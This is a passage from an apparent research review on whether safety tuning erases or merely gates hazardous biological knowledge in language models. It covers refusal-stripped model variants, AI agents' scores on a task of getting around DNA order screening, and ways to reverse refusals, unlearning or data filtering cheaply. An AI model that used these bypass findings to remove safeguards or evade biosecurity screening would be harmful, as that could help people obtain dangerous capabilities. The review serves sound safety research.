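On the open requests, the helpful-only models refused far less than the originals but did not clearly give more correct answers. Between 5% and 23% of their replies were correct, compared with 15% to 18% for the originals. Some of the grading must be wrong, because the safety-tuned 3B model was graded as refusing 84% of requests and answering 18% correctly, which adds up to 102%.

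Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice results more for this reason. With only 39 requests, a single answer also changes the score by almost three percentage points. But the stable multiple-choice accuracy doesn't prove that the helpful-only versions gave good written answers.

The experiment also started from models that Meta had already tuned, so it can't show what that tuning did to the knowledge in the base models. The scores for OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 are evidence of how tuning affected knowledge in those models.

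In the same paper, two closed models with similar knowledge refused dangerous requests at very different rates. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, scored 70% to 75% on the chemistry questions, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests, while o1 complied with 10% to 15%.

### Virology tests of GPT-6.2 Astra

WMDP is too easy to separate the best models of 2026, and evaluators now rely more on tests such as the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). VCT questions, some of which include images, are about practical problems in virology experiments, such as working out why an experiment failed or gave an odd result. The knowledge they require often comes from laboratory experience and seldom appears in textbooks.

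Answers on VCT are also harder to guess, because a model has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. With five statements, there are 31 possible selections, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on WMDP.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, ran VCT on several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2 December 2026), the variants shared one underlying checkpoint but had different safeguards. Some had the full safeguards of the public product. One had its biological classifiers switched off but could still refuse. Another, called "railfree", had neither biological classifiers nor biological refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* uses "railfree" to mean "helpful-only".

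Four variants scored about 59% to 62% on VCT, where experts averaged 21.6%. The first variant with its classifiers off also scored about 61% on a newer version of the test designed to resist shortcuts, so clues in the original questions probably don't explain its high score. The scores were about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, though the new model did worse than its predecessor on a molecular biology test and a test of highly specialised knowledge.

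Refusals varied much more. SecureBio measured them on a separate task in which an agent tries to get around the screening of DNA orders.

| GPT-6.2 Astra variant | Requests refused on the screening task |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards | 100% |

OpenAI supplied the updated version after SecureBio reported that the first one hardly ever refused. The updated version, only days apart from the first, refused almost always, and the VCT scores of the two were in the same narrow range. The first version refused in only 2.1% of cases, but it didn't fully help in all the others, because it sometimes replaced the dangerous input with a harmless one before continuing. The railfree variant scored 69.8% on the task, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree version.

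The similar VCT scores are "refusal-corrected", which means that SecureBio left out refused questions and calculated accuracy on the rest. This is the right way to estimate what a model knows, but not what a user could get from it. If a model refused 60 of 100 questions and got 24 of the other 40 right, its corrected score would be 60%, but a user would have received only 24 correct answers.

The correction can also distort comparisons if a model refuses mainly the hardest or most hazardous questions, since the remaining ones would be easier. In another report, SecureBio noted that Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on some of its tests. Their corrected scores on those tests are less reliable than the scores of a railfree model that answers every question.

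A refusal rate for a closed model can also go out of date without any change to the model's weights. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that, while its refusal benchmark was being finalised, refusals of hazardous questions by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose by almost 30% because of a new block in the service through which users reach the model. Gemini answered as many permitted questions as before.

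### From answering questions to doing the work

Even a difficult question-and-answer test does not measure the ability to carry out a task from start to finish. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in eight models working as agents, which could write and run code, check the results and try again. The three tasks were designing DNA fragments that fit together, getting around DNA order screening, and programming a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA. Software graded the finished work and gave partial credit for each requirement met.

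Each model attempted each task ten times. For comparison, biologists with a PhD or similar experience and at least two years of programming had up to five hours per task.

| Task | Experts, average | Models, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 33% | 70% to 100% |
| Getting around screening | 22% | 39% to 78% |
| Programming the robot | 20% | 51% to 100% |

The scores again leave out refusals. Three models refused the screening task every time and a fourth refused it more than 90% of the time, so the range of scores for that task covers only the other four models. Those four include both open-weight models in the study, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5.

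The models did best on tasks with published instructions and worst on the screening task, which has no published method. WMDP can hardly be used to measure this difference, because the answers to all its questions have already been written down. Liu and colleagues also tried the robot task in a real laboratory with an older OpenAI model, o4-mini. A person passed error messages to the model until the program ran, and the robot then assembled the DNA correctly in all three experiments.

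The comparison with experts probably overstates the models' advantage. Every task required code, and some experts lost marks for programming mistakes. Biologists would normally design DNA fragments with a dedicated program or by hand. The results show that agents can do this work to a high standard, but not that they are two or three times as good at it as a biologist using familiar tools.

ABC-Bench measures real capability more closely than WMDP does, but it is worse at isolating the knowledge stored in a model's weights. Agents could search the web on two of the three tasks, so a model might succeed using information it had just found. The tasks also require following long instructions and using tools, which base models do badly, so a base model's failure would be weak evidence about its knowledge of biology. Researchers therefore still rely largely on multiple-choice tests, despite their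 flaws, to compare a base model with its tuned version.

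## Whether safety tuning removes knowledge or blocks access to it

Safety-tuned models keep nearly all of their accuracy on tests of hazardous knowledge, which suggests that tuning blocks access to the knowledge without removing it. This view, the gating thesis, rests on three premises:

- Tuned models score about as well on knowledge tests as versions without safety tuning.
- Reversing a model's refusals takes far less training than teaching it the knowledge would.
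- Traces of the suppressed content remain inside the tuned model.

Together these premises make a strong case that safety tuning blocks access to knowledge rather than removing it. A model that had lost its knowledge of chemistry would do badly on chemistry questions, would have to relearn the subject before it could help anyone, and would contain no trace of the missing facts. But each premise is weak without the others. An average score can stay level while particular facts disappear, a model that has stopped refusing may give wrong answers, and a trace may be too faint for the model to use. Much of the evidence also concerns toxic language, simple skills or harmless facts, so applying it to hazardous knowledge requires a further inference.

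### What an average score can hide

The tuned version of OLMo 2 got about 11 fewer of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions right than its base version. This is a net difference, so tuning could have made the model miss just 11 questions it used to get right, or miss 111 and get 100 others right for the first time.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) counted how many individual answers went from right to wrong after further training. They tested almost 30 combinations of model and training type on 12 public benchmarks. Instruction tuning of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in culture and factual knowledge, but it also produced large gains in mathematics. Larger models forgot less.

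Some of these changes are only luck, since a model that guesses may be right before tuning and wrong afterwards. For a test with *k* options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that change this way as:

*F*<sub>chance</sub> = (1 − *a*<sub>before</sub>)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *a*<sub>after</sub>)

where *a* is the model's accuracy. They subtract this from the observed forgetting. For OLMo 2 the formula gives 3.7%, or about 47 questions. The real figure could be higher, because a model that had to guess an answer once will probably have to guess it again, and a blind guess among four options is wrong 75% of the time. On that assumption luck would account for about 8% of the questions, and the corrected figures would still overstate forgetting.

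A wrong answer after tuning doesn't prove that the model has lost the fact. Harmon and colleagues point out that the tuned model may have become harder to question. For instance, when they asked a model specialised in programming about an American president, it could add code after its reply, which made the intended answer hard to extract.

Forgetting also depends on the training method. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that training models to imitate another model's answers caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning did, and developers use both methods for safety. The premise about test accuracy holds for knowledge overall, but tuning could still erase some individual facts.

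### Refusal in the first few tokens

Lin and colleagues found that the base and chat versions of Llama-2 differed most in the opening words of a reply, but most of their requests were harmless. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, looked for the same pattern with 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 judged 69% of the replies from base Llama-2-7B and 85% of those from base Gemma-7B to be harmful. When they started each base model's replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2% and 1%, about the same as the tuned versions' normal rates of 0% and 2%.

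The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text that people who start refusing usually continue. Safety tuning could therefore produce good test results just by making a refusal likely in the first few words.

To find out whether tuning works this way, Qi and colleagues had the base and tuned versions read the same harmful answers and compared their predictions at every token. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

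*D* = Σ *p*<sub>tuned</sub> ln(*p*<sub>tuned</sub>/*p*<sub>base</sub>)

The sum runs over every token that could come next, and *D* is zero when the two versions agree exactly. *D* was much higher for the first few tokens than for later ones. The usual training data would explain this, since people who write example refusals start refusing at the first word and rarely write a reply that begins harmfully and then stops.

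If a tuned model predicts the middle of a harmful answer much as its base version does, it probably still has whatever knowledge the base version used. This inference is weaker for specific facts, because most tokens in any answer are ordinary words, and a change in the probability of a few technical terms would barely affect the average across tokens. Also, a jailbroken GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, and they may have contained few hazardous facts.

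The same work supports the premise that refusals are easy to reverse. After only six fine-tuning updates to its weights, the tuned Llama-2 gave harmful answers 88% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six updates could hardly have taught the model a science, but GPT-4 judged whether the answers were harmful, and a harmful answer can be wrong. Dombrowski and colleagues provide the missing evidence. They found that removing the safeguards from their models hardly changed multiple-choice accuracy.

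Newer training methods can make refusal less shallow. The method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe text about three times as much in total as standard DPO, and the effect lasted well past the opening of the reply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signal of harm grows stronger as a harmful reply continues, though it is clear only at the special tokens that mark an assistant's turn. A model that can stop halfway through a harmful answer is safer, but it may contain just as much hazardous knowledge as one that can't.

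### Wrappers

Researchers can see more clearly what fine-tuning changes when they use small artificial tasks, because they know exactly what the model learned beforehand. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small models to count how often the letters a, b and c appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the models to count only b, using strings in which b appeared exactly once more than a. A model could get the right answer by counting a, as before, and adding one.

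Models that had seen few examples of counting b during pretraining did roughly that. They failed on strings that broke the pattern, and a linear probe (a formula fitted to a model's internal activity) could still recover the number of a's. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability and damaged the new one. Jain and colleagues call such a small addition to an existing ability a "wrapper".

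The team also retrained the fine-tuned models to count a again. This took between 100 and 1,000 steps when pretraining had covered counting b well, compared with about 4,500 steps for a model that had learned only to count b. The ratio *C*<sub>recover</sub>/*C*<sub>teach</sub> was therefore between 0.02 and 0.22, which indicates gating. When pretraining had barely covered counting b, recovery took about 3,000 steps, a ratio of 0.67. The old ability was still there in these models, but recovering it took only a third fewer steps than teaching it to the comparison model.

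In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues took models that write short children's stories, fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists, and then retrained them to write twists again. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the tuning method that suppressed twists best, at two learning rates, and for a model that had never seen stories with twists.

| Retraining steps | Tuned to avoid twists | Never saw twists |
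|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% and 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% and 44% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% and 81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% and 81% | 81% |

All three models started at 12%, so their initial behaviour didn't show which ones already knew how to write a twist, but retraining did. The exact figures are uncertain, since each probably comes from only 16 stories, judging by the fact that nearly all the percentages in this experiment are multiples of one-sixteenth. Writing a twist is also a general skill, and the result may not hold for factual knowledge.

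### Bypassed toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied preference training in a real language model, the 355-million-parameter GPT-2. Some of the layers in such a model store a large set of vectors, each of which makes certain words more likely. A layer's output is their weighted sum:

output = Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub>**v**<sub>*i*</sub>

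The vectors **v**<sub>*i*</sub> are part of the model's fixed weights, while the multipliers *m*<sub>*i*</sub> depend on the text so far. The researchers found vectors that promoted insults and obscenities, and subtracting one of them during generation made the output less toxic.

The researchers then used DPO to train GPT-2 to prefer non-toxic continuations. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average Perspective toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic vectors hardly changed, but their multipliers fell because many tiny changes in earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state away from the region that activated the vectors. A small edit to the weights reactivated them and brought the score back to 0.458.

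This is direct evidence of gating, but only for toxic language in a small, old model. The tiny size of the changes is also only weak evidence that tuning preserves knowledge. If changes this small can halve a model's toxicity, others of the same size might make a rarely used fact unreliable.

The bypass in GPT-2 was spread over many layers, whereas Jain and colleagues found compact wrappers. Lee, Bai and colleagues suspect the results differ because preference training, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, penalises a model for moving far from its original behaviour, which favours many small changes over one large one. If they are right, different stages of safety tuning may block the same content in different ways.

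### Traces of facts and refused answers

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared where base and tuned models store simple facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced one piece of its internal activity with the corresponding piece recorded when it processed a true statement about Paris. If the model then became more likely to judge the statement true, that piece carried relevant knowledge. They repeated this for every layer and word to map where the model stored the knowledge.

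The maps for Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version were almost identical, with correlations of at least 0.98 on seven sets of statements. The team set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing them, so some of this agreement comes from places that store nothing relevant. In a more informative test, the team copied activity between the two models. Copying from the base model to the tuned one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Tuning had evidently kept the old representations usable and added new ones.

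In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied answers that tuned models usually refuse to give, such as a country's average IQ or the rate of drug abuse in an occupation. They fitted linear probes to the activity of base models reading a neutral sentence about each country or occupation, then applied the probes to the tuned versions. For many questions, these probes predicted the numbers the tuned models gave when jailbroken about as well as probes fitted to the tuned models themselves. The base-model probes often failed for political figures and invented names.

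The refused content had therefore at least partly survived tuning in a form the base model already used. But much of it is closer to prejudice than to knowledge, and Shrivastava and Holtzman do not treat the numbers as true. A single number per country is also much simpler than a laboratory procedure, so the experiment does not show whether complicated hazardous knowledge also survives.

In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) attribute harmful output to a few neurons near the end of the model that act as a "gating mechanism", which is a more literal gate than their data support. Replacing whole late layers had a clear effect, but replacing small groups of neurons had no statistically significant effect. They interpret the second result as a sign that very few neurons are involved, though an effect spread thinly over many neurons would look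 the same.

### Relearning tests

Unlike ordinary safety tuning, unlearning methods are designed to erase knowledge. If unlearning still leaves most of that knowledge in the weights, safety tuning is unlikely to remove more.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If a method has fully removed that fact, the weights should be no different, apart from chance, than they would have been if the year were 1949. In mathematical terms, the mutual information between the weights after unlearning, *U*(θ), and the answer, *Y*, is zero:

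*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

Nobody can check directly whether safety tuning removes knowledge or blocks access to it, because that would require training models on alternative histories. Researchers can estimate the answer with a relearning test. They choose facts that a model knows and that can't be inferred from one another, such as the dates of unrelated events. They apply an unlearning method to all of the facts, retrain the model on some, and test it on the rest. If the model can then give the dates it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in the weights, and retraining only restored access to them.

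Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 8B, using dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Each dataset had five groups of 157 questions. They retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The three unlearning methods penalised the model for predicting the targeted text, disrupted its internal activity on that text, or trained it on wrong answers. Deeb and Roger considered only cases in which the model's accuracy on other subjects fell by at most 5%.

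The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out questions after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method.

The 88% recovery rate needs a correction for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 60% on four-option questions. Random guessing would score 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, and after correction the model would still have kept about 79% of its knowledge.

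The result was different for the birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Recovery remained high for the method that disrupts internal activity but was below 35% for the other two. Guessing alone could produce a rate that low, so those two methods may have removed the birth years almost completely. Researchers who test an unlearning method only on facts they taught the model themselves could easily overestimate how well it works on pretrained knowledge.

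A high recovery rate is also more informative than a low one. If a method hid each fact in a different way, retraining on some facts might not bring back the others, even though all of them were still in the weights.

Other studies have also recovered knowledge after unlearning, a result that *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as consistent.

### A base-like version of gpt-oss-20b

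In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model with safety tuning. Less than two weeks later the researcher Jack Morris published a lightly retrained version called gpt-oss-20b-base. According to VentureBeat (2025), this version continued ordinary text as a base model would and produced material that OpenAI's version refused to write. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried.

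The book passages are the most relevant result. Light retraining could make a model more willing to continue a text, but it is unlikely to have taught the model long passages word for word, so OpenAI's weights probably contained them already. However, the test used only six excerpts, and the article gives no result for the original model on them.

The name "base" is misleading, because Morris had tuned a new model, not recovered the one OpenAI started from. Many different sets of weights can produce similar text. Morris accepted this objection, saying the retraining had recovered the base model's distribution (its probabilities for the next token) "with some error", but not its weights. OpenAI had not published the original base model, so outsiders could not measure the error.

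Some of OpenAI's tuning also remained. The new model sometimes behaved like a polite chatbot again when the prompt looked like a conversation with an assistant, and it could still work through reasoning tasks in the original chat format. The case shows that light retraining can bring back base-like behaviour. It is weak evidence about hazardous knowledge, though, because short tests of willingness do not measure whether the dangerous answers were correct.

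### Methods that aim for removal

Knowledge can be removed from a model, but doing so has drawbacks. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages until the two were nearly indistinguishable. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. Its weights still held some knowledge of Korean, even though its outputs had nearly matched those of the English-only model.

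They also trained a new network from random weights to imitate the English-only model. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. This kind of imitation, called distillation, passed on the behaviour without the hidden knowledge. It worked similarly when the imitated model had gone through ordinary unlearning.

Distillation into a new network takes far more computing power than fine-tuning. Lee, Foote and colleagues reduced the amount needed by partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights and then repairing them through distillation. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing power to produce. On WMDP, using Google's Gemma 2 2B, the method slowed relearning but reduced general knowledge scores by about 5%, a trade-off similar to that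 of rival methods. The researchers think their repair training was too short, since it used only 0.015% as much data as pretraining.

Two methods from 2026 try to remove knowledge more deeply without a new network. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changes how the training program calculates weight updates. After unlearning, the researchers retrained each model on a tenth of the removed material. One version stayed close to a model that had never seen any of the material, while versions with conventional updates revealed more of it. *KUDA* (2026) reports that its unlearned models resisted three recovery attempts, but none involved retraining, which is usually the harder test. One of the attempts stored the weights less precisely to try to undo small changes.

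These methods weaken any claim that further training can only hide knowledge, but they do little to challenge the view that safety tuning in today's models blocks access to knowledge without removing it. Developers do not ordinarily scramble a model's weights or train a new network to teach a model to refuse.

### Recovery or new learning

The most serious objection to relearning tests is that they may teach the model the knowledge they are supposed to detect. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Microsoft's Phi-1.5 on multiple-choice questions about some invented authors and tested it on questions about other invented authors. The model was older than the dataset, so it could not have known about any of them. Its accuracy on the unseen authors still rose significantly, so the questions must have shared patterns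 that it could learn.

WMDP has the same weakness. A model that learned during retraining to pick the longest option could gain about 20 points on the biology questions without recovering any biology. Removing overlapping questions, as Deeb and Roger did, would not remove this clue. But they also found high recovery for historical dates, where every option is a year and length doesn't help identify the answer. When they retrained a model that had never seen the invented birth years, it reached only 31%, not far above chance. Shared patterns therefore probably explain some of the recovery on WMDP but not the overall result.

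Prompts can also carry information into a model. Feng and colleagues calculate that a 100-token prompt can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the roughly 1,430 needed to specify the answers to 55% of WMDP's biology questions. A published attack had used a prompt of that length to raise an unlearned model's score to nearly 55%. The calculation shows only that the prompt had room for the answers. The attackers had built it from fewer than ten questions, which could not have contained the answers to all the others. Feng and colleagues' own prompt raised a model's score from 40% to 54%, but they had developed it on a copy of the model trained on the whole test.

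Examining a model's internal activity avoids the need for retraining. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) copy internal activity from an unlearned model into the original and measure how much worse the original becomes at predicting the targeted fact. They divide this drop by the drop caused by activity from a model that never saw the fact. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means it is as absent as in a model that never learned it. As a check, they scored models that had never seen half of the targeted material and got results between 0.46 and 0.50. In a comparison using 150 unlearned models, their score was more reliable than 19 other measures, and in case studies it detected knowledge that some of the others had missed.

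Their method and a fair relearning test both require a model that never saw the targeted facts. When those facts are about invented authors, researchers can train one in hours. To measure *C*<sub>recover</sub>/*C*<sub>teach</sub> for hazardous biology in a safety-tuned model, they would need a comparable model that had learned everything except the hazardous material, so they would have to filter the data before pretraining.

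## Filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data

A developer can also filter the training data to keep hazardous knowledge out of a base model. If the data never included the dangerous material, safety tuning has no hazardous knowledge to suppress, and anyone who wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it. Filtering works as a safeguard only if little hazardous text gets past the filter and teaching the missing subject takes substantial resources.

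### A word list and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed public test of data filtering. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models of the same design from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how strictly the team filtered text related to biological weapons out of their training data. The team built its cleaned-up versions of WMDP's biology questions to evaluate these filters.

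The first stage of the filter is a word list. To build it, the team had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on hazardous biology and related subjects, then discarded terms too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. A text search flags any document that contains at least two of these terms. It flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents, and the rest needed no further checks.

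In the second stage, a small classifier estimated the probability that each flagged document contained hazardous knowledge. The filter kept a flagged document only if this estimate was below a threshold the team set at about 1%. Building the two-stage filter and running it on all the data added 0.83% to the compute used for training.

The word list alone removes a lot of harmless text. In a test on labelled documents, it caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. More than a third of the test documents were hazardous. Such documents are far rarer on the web, so false alarms must make up a larger share of what the list flags there. When the team raised the classifier's threshold to 50%, the two stages together removed only 0.94% of pretraining documents.

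### How much knowledge filtering removes

The table compares an unfiltered model with four filtered ones. "Midtraining" is the last 50 billion tokens, which contained extra scientific text and instruction data. The first two columns of scores give accuracy on the robust multiple-choice questions and on the cloze questions, where the model can't see the answer options. Guessing would score 25% on either. The last column gives the average score on four general tests.

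| Filter in pretraining | Filter in midtraining | Robust questions | Cloze questions | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Word list only | Word list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Word list only | Both stages | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Both stages | Both stages | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Both stages | Word list only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

On the cloze questions, every filter brought the model's score to within two points of guessing. The multiple-choice results are less clear. The strictest filter cut the share of robust questions the model could answer, corrected for guessing, from 24% to 14%. The model may have answered the remaining 14% by using general biology to rule out wrong options, or by using clues in the wording that the team's checks missed.

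Filtering did little harm to general ability. The average score fell by half a point with the strictest filter and rose slightly with the others. Most of the largest rise came from a single test of predicting the last word of a passage, so that rise is weak evidence that filtering improves a model.

However, these models were weak. The team trained them only until the unfiltered one reached about 50% on WMDP's biology questions, whereas base OLMo 2, a model of similar size, scores 67%. The unfiltered model could answer only about 15% of the cloze questions without guessing, so there was little knowledge for the filter to keep out. A more capable model might infer more of the missing material from the biology left in its training data.

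Anthropic found a smaller effect in its own models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and trained new models on what was left. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. The team describes this as a 33% reduction because it counts only the margin above guessing:

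(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Both descriptions are correct, but the second can make the change sound much larger than three questions in a hundred. The unfiltered model had little hazardous knowledge to begin with. Scores for general knowledge, science, code and prose did not fall significantly. The team picked this result from several filter settings, so the trade-off may look slightly better than it would in a fresh test.

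Chen and colleagues' experiment also showed how hard it is to judge a filter without training a model on its output. They compared six ways of detecting harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given a written description of the harmful content, did best on labelled examples, just ahead of a much smaller model trained for the task. But when they added Claude as a second check after the small model, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous questions. The team suspected that the labelled examples, which were machine-written answers to exam questions, differed too much from real web pages.

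### Filtering single tokens

Removing whole documents discards harmless text and can still leave hazardous phrases in documents that look harmless. GPT-2, for instance, learned some basic French from stray phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities, so Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and tried to preserve the models' knowledge of biology.

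A classifier first marks every token in the training text as medical or not. The training program then leaves the medical tokens out of the loss:

loss = −Σ *m*<sub>*i*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>

Here *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to token *i*, and *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is 0 for medical tokens and 1 for all others. One version, loss masking, leaves the medical tokens in the context but does not train the model to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never receives them as input.

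To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford calculated how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one:

slowdown = computing power used by the filtered model / computing power an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest model, token removal caused a slowdown of more than 7,000-fold, compared with about 30-fold for document filtering. The model trained with token removal was no better at medical text than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The slowdown grew with model size. The 7,000-fold figure doesn't measure how much computing power an attacker would need to restore the knowledge, because retraining on medical text teaches a model medicine far more efficiently than training on text with the medicine removed.

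The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their written answers were often nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other sciences or the humanities.

The method depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more tokens and training a larger model, but the model then performs somewhat worse on other subjects. Hazardous biology would probably be harder to label than medicine, because it shares most of its vocabulary with legitimate virology.

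Rathi and Radford tested whether filtering makes it harder to teach a model to refuse questions on the filtered subject, since a model that knows nothing about a subject may not recognise questions on it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary requests. The model trained with token removal refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and hardly ever refused ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

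The researchers think the model trained with token removal learned to refuse when it saw unfamiliar tokens, which is easier than judging whether a question is medical. In another test that supports this, linear probes separated medical from non-medical text nearly as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but had trouble separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore find it hard to train such a model to refuse questions about one part of the missing subject while answering questions about another.

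### How long the ignorance lasts

Anyone who has a model's weights can try to train it on the subject that was filtered out. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on papers about hazardous and related biology from the WMDP corpus. The models substantially resisted this attack through 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier studies of comparable attacks had used at most 3,000 steps, and existing safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred.

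The study compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of further training that scrambles a model's internal activity when it reads hazardous text. The two methods did about equally well before any retraining. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking and had no effect on the filtered models' scores. This would be expected if circuit breaking blocks access to knowledge the model still has, while filtering prevents the model from learning it.

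Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05% of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands. They think finding good training text would be harder, since creating WMDP and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already has the text could reverse this filter for under $100 in computing costs.

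Rathi and Radford also found that filtering withstood retraining better than unlearning did, but the advantage depended on the type of filter. They retrained their 1.8-billion-parameter models until each predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model. The model trained with token removal needed 13 times as many tokens to reach that point as a model that had gone through unlearning. The model trained with loss masking needed three times as many, and the one trained with document filtering needed 1.5 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues report a much larger advantage for document filtering, more than tenfold, but the two teams used different subjects, models and comparison methods.

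In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) used much shorter retraining runs and found that the advantage of a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* could disappear or even reverse without any change in what the models knew. Missing information may therefore not be what slows retraining.

The study by Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, gives the clearest estimate of what it takes to recover filtered knowledge. They studied protein language models, which learn to predict hidden amino acids in a protein much as a language model predicts words. Developers of biological models often rely on filtering because they release the weights and don't want the models to help design dangerous viruses. The team trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters, some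 on all the data and some without viral proteins.

Filtering mainly affected the models' predictions about viral proteins. One test correlated the models' predictions of how mutations affect a protein with laboratory measurements. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071, about a third as much, with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both cases.

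The losses were uneven across virus families, however. In the largest filtered model, retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the measured decline in predicting hidden amino acids. They were also the only family in the mutation test for which the team could be confident of any decline.

Retraining on the removed proteins restored almost all the lost performance at every model size. For the largest model, the most expensive test took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end processor, cost $47 to $79, and slightly worsened the model's predictions for other proteins. These estimates leave out the cost of finding the data, but most of the relevant sequences are public. Cost rose with model size, so it might become an obstacle for much larger models. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and stopped well before the effect of filtering had levelled off, so longer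 training might have increased that effect.

The filtered model regained some of its lost ability without viral data. After the team fine-tuned it on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, its predictions for viral proteins improved enough to close 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same fine-tuning improved the unfiltered model, which stayed ahead. The data company Scale reports that harmful knowledge may likewise persist in Evo 2, a DNA model whose developers had filtered dangerous pathogens out of the training data. A model can't have memorised sequences it never saw, so it probably inferred some of their properties from related organisms.

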